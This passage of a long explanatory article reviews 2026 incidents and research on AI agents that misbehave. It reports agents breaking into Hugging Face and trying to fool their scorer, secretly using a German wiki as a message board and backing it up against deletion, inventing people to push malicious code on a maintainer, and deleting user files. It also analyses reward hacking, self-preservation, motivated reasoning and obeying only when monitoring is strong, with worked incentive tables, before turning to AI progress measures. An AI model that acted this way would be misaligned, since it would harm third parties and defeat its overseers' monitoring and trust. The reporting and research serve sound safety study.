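OpenAI and the outside team agree on the main events. OpenAI also describes the earlier warnings and the damage to its own systems, but it mostly summarises the agents' reasoning, while Wijk and colleagues quote it at length. Neither account is a full check on the other. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its contents.

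OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Their AI analysis attributed that motive to about 60% of the agents and found that about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives were hard to separate. Agents that try to deceive whatever checks their work are harder to deal with than agents that steal answers, because companies can hide the answers better but depend on such checks throughout training.

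OpenAI also calls the incident "an outlier scenario", caused by an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own evidence shows that the tendencies were growing before the July test began. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, and found that the model had probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

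When OpenAI runs the agents with the instructions and software from its commercial products, their tendency to attack outside systems during the test can fall by a factor of more than 100. If this holds up, a customer's agent would be much less likely to do what these agents did. But the result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own experiments, and companies often run their research agents without those protections.

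### The German wiki

About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents began to take over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents started posting links there on 24 May, and they made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They were using the site as a message board. Its moderator deleted the pages one by one, every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours according to Business Today (2026). When the agents detected the deletions, they began making backup copies.

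The public learned of this only because outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had by then published a detailed report on an attack that began in a very similar way.

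Volunteers then started looking too, and within a week they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are a handful of posts. Many of them lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company's agents were responsible.

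### The British test

The next case involved a different company's model and an attempt to deceive real people. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well new models can hack. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

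Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and because AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately given the agents internet access.

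In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was alert.

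This incident comes closest to the second stage of the scenario Bengio described to AFP, in which agents persuade individual people to do what suits the AI. The attempt failed, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It may have thought some of them were part of the exercise.

AISI had also made mistakes in setting up some runs, so the challenge seemed impossible to solve within the rules, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But the agent also misbehaved in some AISI runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

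### Tests, ordinary use and actual harm

The two most alarming episodes, at Hugging Face and in Britain, both began in hacking tests. Unlike in the blackmail experiment of 2025, the agents reached real companies and real people. But because the developers had told the agents to hack something and had turned off safety filters that their customers' agents would have, the tests are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they will do it elsewhere.

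The evidence from ordinary use is less dramatic. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files and entire working databases without their consent. AI wrote the entry's summary from press coverage, so the summary is weak evidence for the details. OpenAI has also described misbehaviour by a model that its own staff were using. In one case, which OpenAI judged low in severity, the model connected to other computers without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to its user's colleagues.

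The known harms are the theft of one company's code and data, unauthorised use of accounts and programs belonging to at least two other organisations or people, a volunteer's wasted evenings, and deleted files for an unknown number of users. Nobody is known to have been injured. Developers regained control each time, so none of the incidents meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Losing a business database is serious for its owner, but an agent can cause that without deception or planning, so it supports a warning about unreliable software more strongly than one about AI that resists human control.

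### Are there more incidents, or more reports?

Better reporting explains some of the apparent rise. The wiki incident began in May but became public in September, which made it seem that more had happened in late summer than actually had. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board, but the public heard about it only after the July attack. The volunteers found more websites because they had started looking for them. OpenAI disclosed six further cases on 16 September, less than two weeks after outsiders exposed the wiki incident.

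Differences in openness can also distort comparisons between companies. In METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 cases come from Anthropic's recent reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more incidents will have more in the catalogue, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that much worse cases may be missing because companies did not report or never noticed them.

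There is some evidence that the behaviour itself got worse. The most useful comes from OpenAI, which searched its training records for the same behaviour throughout a single training run and found more of it later on. A change in reporting could not have produced that rise. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk in tests of earlier models, and it says July was the first time it had seen such clear deception in the real world without specific prompting. This is weaker evidence, because AISI is still checking its past tests for cases it missed.

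The incidents have almost certainly become more severe. Bengio and colleagues found no fully autonomous attack for their February survey, and a break-in at a company like Hugging Face would have been hard to miss. It is much less clear how often agents misbehave. Companies are running far more agents for longer, so incidents could increase even if each agent behaved better. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents were running and how closely people were watching them, and companies mostly don't disclose this.

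### How much have independent experts validated?

Bengio's description fits the Hugging Face incident well. The victim detected the attack without OpenAI's help, and the outside team read the agents' reasoning. Independent researchers also reconstructed the wiki incident, which OpenAI then acknowledged. The British case is well documented too, although AISI was investigating its own test. AISI plans an outside review with METR.

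"Many" overstates the number of experts, since only three outsiders analysed the Hugging Face transcripts inside OpenAI. An unreliable AI system did most of the reading. One of the three later called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which is close to Bengio's view but was presented as a personal opinion.

These experts confirmed that agents broke into computers, coordinated with each other and falsified records. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. Bengio has views on all three questions, and much of his warning depends on those views.

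## Why would today's training produce such behaviour?

The outside investigators reported what OpenAI's agents did in July, but they did not examine how training had led to it. Bengio's post of 11 September offers answers, which he calls hypotheses. If they are right, such misbehaviour could become more severe as AI systems grow more capable, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models. Tighter security would help, but it would not remove the cause.

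### From imitation to reward

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text that people wrote with goals in mind, such as winning an argument or selling something. Bengio points out that a model that reproduces their patterns of writing also takes on their goals, although no developer chose them.

Reinforcement learning then selects behaviour by its results. It makes right answers, completed tasks and pleasing replies more likely, but only as far as the developers' scoring procedure can detect them. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program and is rewarded when the program passes a set of tests. It could fix the program or change the tests so that they always pass. If the score depends only on the test results, both methods earn the full reward and training can strengthen either. Researchers call the second method "reward hacking".

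Rewards stop when training ends, since their only use was to adjust the network's weights. By Bengio's account, the finished model still behaves as if they were coming. Training has favoured weights that make the model predict the likely effects of actions and choose those that lead to certain outcomes, and the model keeps those weights in use. Bengio treats this as an approximate search for the action most likely to succeed, and thinks that larger models with longer training search better. He therefore predicts what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in their place.

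Most of the argument depends on that last step, which is less certain than the others. Training shows at most that a model does well on the kinds of task it was trained on. The model may have learned to seek whatever is rewarded, or it may have learned many habits that happened to be rewarded. It can be hard to tell which until the model is in an unfamiliar situation.

Bengio's wording can make the step seem easier than it is, even though he uses "seek" and "try" only as shorthand and does not mean that the systems are conscious. When he compares models with people, he means that the models' outputs resemble the human writing they learned from. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, objects to the AI industry's habit of explaining what models do by their supposed intentions. Such language can shift blame from a company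 to its product. Bengio tries to prevent this by writing that his choice of words should not absolve developers, because the behaviour results from the path they chose.

Developers do have a way to stop reinforcement learning from taking a model too far from its imitation of people. They subtract a charge from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ pretrained model)

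Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible outputs differ, and β scales the penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Bengio co-wrote, that this penalty is an unreliable safeguard when the pretrained model is purely a predictor, partly because it grows slowly as actions become less likely under the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gives an action a 1% chance and the new model always takes it, the divergence is about 4.6. For an action with a one-in-a-million chance, it is about 13.8, only three times as much. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty even for behaviour that the pretrained model would almost never produce.

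### Flattery and self-preservation

Flattery takes the fewest assumptions to explain, because alignment training rewards whatever human raters are likely to approve of. Bengio calls pleasing them a vague goal and notes that raters can be "deceived, flattered, or left in the dark about certain schemes". Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that praises it to an honest one. Training on their choices will push the model towards praise, even though nobody asked for flattery. Bengio adds that the results are sometimes tragic, because a model can confirm and amplify a user's false beliefs or raw emotions.

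Bengio explains self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve almost any other goal. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off. If its chance of staying in operation is s, and its chance of success while operating is p, its overall chance of success is s × p. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 increases that overall chance by about 11%, whether the task is to cure a disease or sort invoices. The same reasoning applies to learning about the world and gaining control over it.

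*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from LawZero, cites theoretical work by several authors suggesting that self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimisation. But the strength of these incentives depends on the goal. An agent that needs an hour to sort some invoices gains almost nothing by surviving until next year. If it also gives weight to people's instructions, it loses something by resisting them, and that loss could easily exceed the benefit of sorting the invoices 11% better.

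Bengio offers imitation as a second cause, since models learn from human writing, which is full of people who struggle to survive and keep control of their circumstances. If self-preservation is instrumental, it should become stronger when shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing its work, whereas imitated self-preservation should appear most readily in situations that resemble familiar stories, whether or not survival helps with the task. The 2025 blackmail experiment can't easily distinguish the two causes, because the threat of replacement gave the model a reason to resist and also resembled a familiar story.

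### Cooperation between agents

Bengio also argues that pursuing reward leads agents to cooperate. When several agents have overlapping goals, each can do better by sharing what it learns and coordinating with the others. This fits the July attack fairly well, since the agents faced similar obstacles and an idea that helped one could help hundreds.

This explanation fits another experiment less well. In a study from two University of California campuses, agents tried several ways to stop other bots from being deleted, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Nobody had told them to, and doing so could conflict with their assigned tasks. It is hard to see what reward an agent would expect for protecting another bot when that interferes with its own work. Imitation of human loyalty seems at least as good an explanation.

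*Liquid Intelligence* argues that there is little empirical support for the rational account of cooperation, in which agents cooperate because they recognise that copies of the same model share their interests. If that account were right, agents should cooperate more with copies than with other models. *Liquid Intelligence* argues that experiments with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, do not show this. The objection is weaker against Bengio's version, which requires only overlapping goals. A more ordinary explanation for the behaviour in July is that OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to work well with other agents.

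### When breaking a rule pays

The agents in July often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, so they had not simply misunderstood them. The post does not fully explain why they broke them anyway. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Bengio, Metger and Baum, 2 December 2026) offers a more formal explanation.

They analyse the incentives in a simplified version of agentic training. An agent earns a positive reward for accomplishing its mission. A monitor watches for violations of the safety rules, and the agent gets a negative reward when the monitor detects one. The monitor is imperfect, so some violations go unpunished. Write H for the average reward from honest work, V for the reward from breaking a rule, q for the chance of detection and P for the penalty. Breaking the rule earns more on average when

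V − qP > H, or in other words q < (V − H) / P

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the task is so hard that honest work earns an average reward of only 0.2. Breaking a rule earns 0.9, minus a penalty of 2 if the monitor detects it. Breaking the rule then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below (0.9 − 0.2) / 2, or 35%.

Now suppose the agent works in two kinds of situation. The monitor catches 5% of violations in one and 90% in the other.

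| Chance of detection | Average reward for obeying | For breaking the rule, penalty of 2 | For breaking the rule, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

A model that can tell the two situations apart gets the most reward by obeying only when disobedience is likely to be caught. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold for obeying from 35% to 17.5%, but a 5% chance of being caught is still below it, so the best policy does not change.

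A less perceptive model would be safer here. If the two situations are equally common, the average chance of detection is 47.5%. A model that can't tell them apart would do better by always obeying, which earns 0.2, than by always breaking the rule, which earns −0.05. Once it learns to recognise weak monitoring, it can earn 0.5 on average by breaking the rule only then. This is one way to understand Bengio, Metger and Baum's claim that, under current methods, more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

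They say that this kind of training favours an "instrumental interpretation" of safety rules. For example, a hacking test might include an instruction to use only one specified flaw. A person would probably treat the instruction as evidence of what the testers care about and infer that breaking into another company is also forbidden. An agent with an instrumental interpretation can explain the rule as well as a person can, but treats it as an obstacle to getting the reward.

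Alignment training may not fix this, because it has the same weakness. If a model can distinguish alignment exercises from ordinary tasks, it can learn to respect the rules in the first and ignore them in the second. Bengio, Metger and Baum accept that better monitors can help. But they expect AIs to keep finding ways around monitors as the monitors improve, and even one failure may be unacceptable if the AI is capable of major harm. They think more training under a safe method would make a model safer rather than less safe, and Bengio is trying to build such a system at LawZero.

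Part of this idea is older than the paper. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying and stealing is indistinguishable in training from a penalty for getting caught at them, and predicts that an AI will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. Bengio, Metger and Baum claim more cautiously that reward optimisation "can favor" treating safety rules as obstacles.

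That caution is appropriate, because an analysis of incentives shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, not that training will find it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. If a model never breaks into another company's computers during training, it is never rewarded for it. In that case, the theory holds only if the model extends smaller violations, such as tampering with a test, to much larger ones.

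The result also depends on the size of the penalty. In the example, a penalty of more than 14 would deter violations even at a 5% chance of detection. A company can set any penalty it likes, unlike a court, which can't fine people more than they own. But monitors raise false alarms as well as missing violations, so a very large penalty can also penalise honest work heavily. With a penalty of 15 and a 2% rate of false alarms, honest work would earn −0.1 on average, while breaking the rule would earn 0.15. No penalty deters a violation that the monitor never detects.

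Another option is to reward honesty more. If an agent earned 0.85 for stopping and reporting that it could not do the task within the rules, breaking them would no longer earn more on average, even with the original penalty and a 5% chance of detection. The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, recommend such credit for cases where agents can erase the evidence. They also find that rare checks can deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives and the agent can't learn in advance when a check will come. So Bengio and his colleagues identify a real weakness in reward-based training, but their paper does not show that it is impossible to fix.

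### Reasoning that justifies the action

Bengio, Metger and Baum extend the argument to what a model writes before it acts. They argue that training can favour "motivated reasoning", which starts from the conclusion one wants and looks for reasons to support it, even when the reward is not directly based on the reasoning. This might happen because a chain of thought that concludes "this is allowed" tends to come before a rewarded violation, while one that concludes "I must not do this" tends to come before an honest failure. When training strengthens the rewarded action, it also strengthens the reasoning that led to it.

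Howe and Carroll (2025) had already observed something similar in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download, in five settings. One setting rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for consistently picking one side of a harmless choice, such as whether to recommend a smaller payment now or a larger one later. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training used the best and worst. The score depended on the answer and its format, with no reward for any particular line of reasoning.

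Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models a written "constitution" whose principles called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed it less and less, and they increasingly misread or played down its principles to justify this. In one case, a model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. A larger AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers checked 50 of its grades and agreed to within one point on 46.

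The justifications also fooled a monitor. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama model to judge whether answers complied with the constitution. As training went on, seeing the reasoning led it to approve more and more answers that it judged to be violations when it saw the final answer alone. Gemini did much better, with at most two such mistakes in 60. But companies usually monitor their models with smaller, cheaper ones, and a small monitor that accepts the justification is unlikely to pass the case on to a larger one.

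Howe and Carroll's results support the claim about reasoning more than the claim about rule-breaking. They rewarded the unwanted behaviour directly and on every example, which they admit leading companies are unlikely to do. They used a single small model and ran each experiment once. Most of their prompts also asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles. When they just told it to follow the principles, it did so more often, although in most settings it still followed them less as training continued. Howe was at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, so the work comes from a group close to his own.

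The same kind of reasoning appears in *Trilemma* (2026), which tests agents when honesty conflicts with confidentiality and finishing a task. In one scenario, Alice and Carol have each privately refused to work with Bob, who can do only one of the available tasks. An agent considers saying that one of the women is well suited to a different task. In its reasoning, it first concedes that this would be a contradiction but ends by calling the claim truthful or defensible. About half of the runs in which agents misdirected people this way ended in motivated reasoning. In most of the others, the agents either raised no objection to what they were doing or openly acknowledged it.

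### The sentence that stopped the cheating

An experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) makes the problem look easier to fix. Seven models worked on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Each model could follow the specification and fail the test, or cheat to pass it.

Five of the models cheated in 70% to 100% of their runs, and in 88% overall. The other two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, never cheated. The researchers then added one sentence that made clear which instruction had priority. No model cheated in the 280 runs with that sentence, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them. Putting the agents under pressure made no difference.

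A clearer rule stopped all the models from cheating, which would be unlikely if they had learned to treat every rule as an obstacle. At least in this test, much of the cheating seems to have come from doubt about which instruction counted. The reasoning of the agents that cheated also supports this explanation. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and others treated a prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". The study compares this with the way human offenders accept a norm in general but set it aside in a particular case.

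Bengio could reply that training decided how the models resolved their doubt. Five of the seven chose the goal that was being measured, as one would expect after training that rewards high scores. The clear sentence may also have changed what the models expected a scorer to reward. But the two Claude models had also gone through reinforcement learning, and they followed the specification without being told, so the details of reward-based training evidently matter a great deal. One good result also does not settle how a company's models will behave elsewhere, since Anthropic also made Mythos 5, which invented people to deceive a programmer in the British test.

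Clear wording can also help when the instruction itself is bad. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares agents ordered to reach a target with agents that merely have an incentive to reach it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused an order to reach a billing target by charging for costlier treatment than patients had received. Under financial pressure without the order, it rewrote the software that assigned and checked the billing codes. When Qwen3.6-27B was ordered to reach a patient satisfaction target, it honestly reported that satisfaction was below the target. With only an incentive, it changed the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93, and its reasoning never mentioned a rule against making up data. The study's explanation is that an explicit order makes the conflict with the rules easier to notice. These are selected cases and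 don't show how often models behave this way, but they suggest that a model may break a rule because the incentive leads it to overlook the rule, without calculating whether it will be caught.

### Do models behave better when they expect a test?

More specifically, the theory predicts that a capable model will obey more when it thinks somebody is checking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest model, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

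The newer model showed the pattern in the worked example. But this is a quick result from one artificial task, and peralice calls it "very tentative". An honest model might also behave differently after such a line if it took the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

The newer model cheated less overall even without the hint, which counts against a simple reading of the claim that more training makes models less safe. On a broader set of tests that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against roughly 30% for the next best model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) likewise describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. But a model could produce such figures either because it had become more honest or because it had become better at recognising tests. Some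 of Fable 5.2's solutions at first looked so honest that the automatic graders seemed to be at fault, but on closer inspection peralice found that the model had made false statements about them.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Most of these experiments measure behaviour without showing what it depends on. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to measure this dependence more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader can be the scoring procedure in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in ordinary use.

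In one example, a user asks a version of a model from late in its training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, so the model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

Asking a model about its grader isn't a reliable test, because models can be suspicious of what they read in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed. They wrote fake research papers, news articles and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain style of programming and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

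grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not) − (rate when the other authority prefers it and the grader does not)

As an invented example, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero would mean that the grader's preference had no more influence than the other authority's.

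They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the gap stayed small. A similar test of honesty had a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, which it then needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks, while the early version's belief made little difference.

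Two results support the measure. When Højmark and colleagues used it on an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat, the gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. It also correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please. But o3 dates from 2025, and OpenAI never released the versions in the study. Safety training might have reduced the effect, or it might have taught the model that graders like honesty. Both would look the same while a grader was watching.

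In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, vigji reported on 4 December. This was one person's project for a course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter. Still, it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce a reward-seeker.

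### Do the models want reward itself?

Some researchers accept the experiments but reject the conclusion that models want reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* counts a model as a true "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could have only one. An agent trained with reward for eating pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward over the pizza. Training adjusts a network so that certain behaviour becomes more likely, but that doesn't necessarily mean the network ends up caring about the reward signal used to adjust it.

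A later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, applies this to recent cases of cheating. A model that tampers with a test may have learned to make tests pass, a habit that earned reward in training but doesn't require the model to represent reward at all. Højmark and colleagues agree that cheating and reward-seeking are different. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeker can behave well whenever it believes that good behaviour scores best.

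One reader of that essay replied that the distinction may be less reassuring than it seems. The reader doubts that o3 would take control of its reward signal if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task" only in certain programming contexts. But what the model treats as "the task" can include tampering with the tests, which makes it closer to what earned reward than to what people intended. If that tendency strengthened and spread to other kinds of work, it could make reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward would. The reader adds that the trend may not continue and might not be very hard to prevent.

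The strict objection does not defeat Bengio's argument, because he claims only that models behave as if they were pursuing what their training rewarded, which is enough to explain flattery and cheating in tests. The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a similar diagnosis without relying on any theory of what models want. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he blames reinforcement learning that optimises for imperfect measures such as user approval and task completion. He proposes simpler measures that are harder to game, and models limited to clearly defined fields.

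The disagreement matters much more for predictions about future systems. A model with a bad habit will probably repeat it in situations similar to those where it learned the habit, and developers can look for the faulty measure and correct it. A model that tracks its grader in general could respond to each correction by learning more about what the grader detects. Bengio's forecast of growing severity assumes models closer to the second kind. The o3 results and Fable 5.2's sensitivity to a single line about testing give that assumption some support, but Olmo 3 and the two Claude models that never cheated suggest that it does not hold for every model trained this way.

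## How fast is AI advancing, and can the companies slow down?

When Bengio says "we're racing", he means both that AI is improving very fast and that its developers are competing to get ahead of each other. Several measures support his claim about speed, but none shows how dangerous that speed is. The competition is real too, but Bengio disagrees with the companies about how much choice it leaves them.

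### Rising test scores

Researchers mostly track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, since early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

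expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the parameter *a* sets how steeply scores on a particular benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

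Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The trend for models without this ability was only 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record was 169. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from the first reasoning models, it would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

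A point on this scale is not a fixed amount of intelligence, any more than a point of IQ is. The margin of error for a recent model is about plus or minus three points. The index also covers only what benchmarks test, and benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

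Progress may also be fastest on the skills that companies focus on in training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

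### Predicting text

In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more basic measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

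The measure is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

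In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to these lines, it fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

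This does not mean that AI is now improving seven times as fast, because the earlier period was unusually slow on this one measure. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Yet they are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the loss does not measure at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

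OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years' worth of research gains at once. The fitted lines fall by an average of just under 0.05 a year over the whole four years, about double the earlier rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up. The next few models will be a better test of this than any further analysis of these 13, because only some of the 13 date from after February.

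Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. METR has been trying to explain why the loss breaks its trend when Epoch AI's index and a similar index don't. One hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site.

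### AI that speeds up AI research

Past trends could be a poor guide to the next few years if AI helps to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Staff at Anthropic add eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did before AI. But writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. A job that took 100 hours would then take 50 + 50/8, or about 56 hours, so the researcher would work 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, would still take 50 hours, however fast the coding became.

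METR (2026) found two estimates in which researchers judged their own gains from using AI. The estimate in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model was around fourfold, and the one from METR's own work was around twofold. Both reports urge great caution, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help. Four of 18 people Anthropic asked said Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

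METR later got much closer access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check them properly, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Tests of public models are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

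*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a more mundane explanation for part of the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning; AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

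AI is clearly doing more of the work, and a twofold gain for individual researchers seems plausible. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this even if AI did all the thinking. The evidence doesn't show that AI has reached that point, but it does make it risky to assume that safety researchers will have as long to prepare for the next generation of models as they had for the last.

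### Is safety keeping up?

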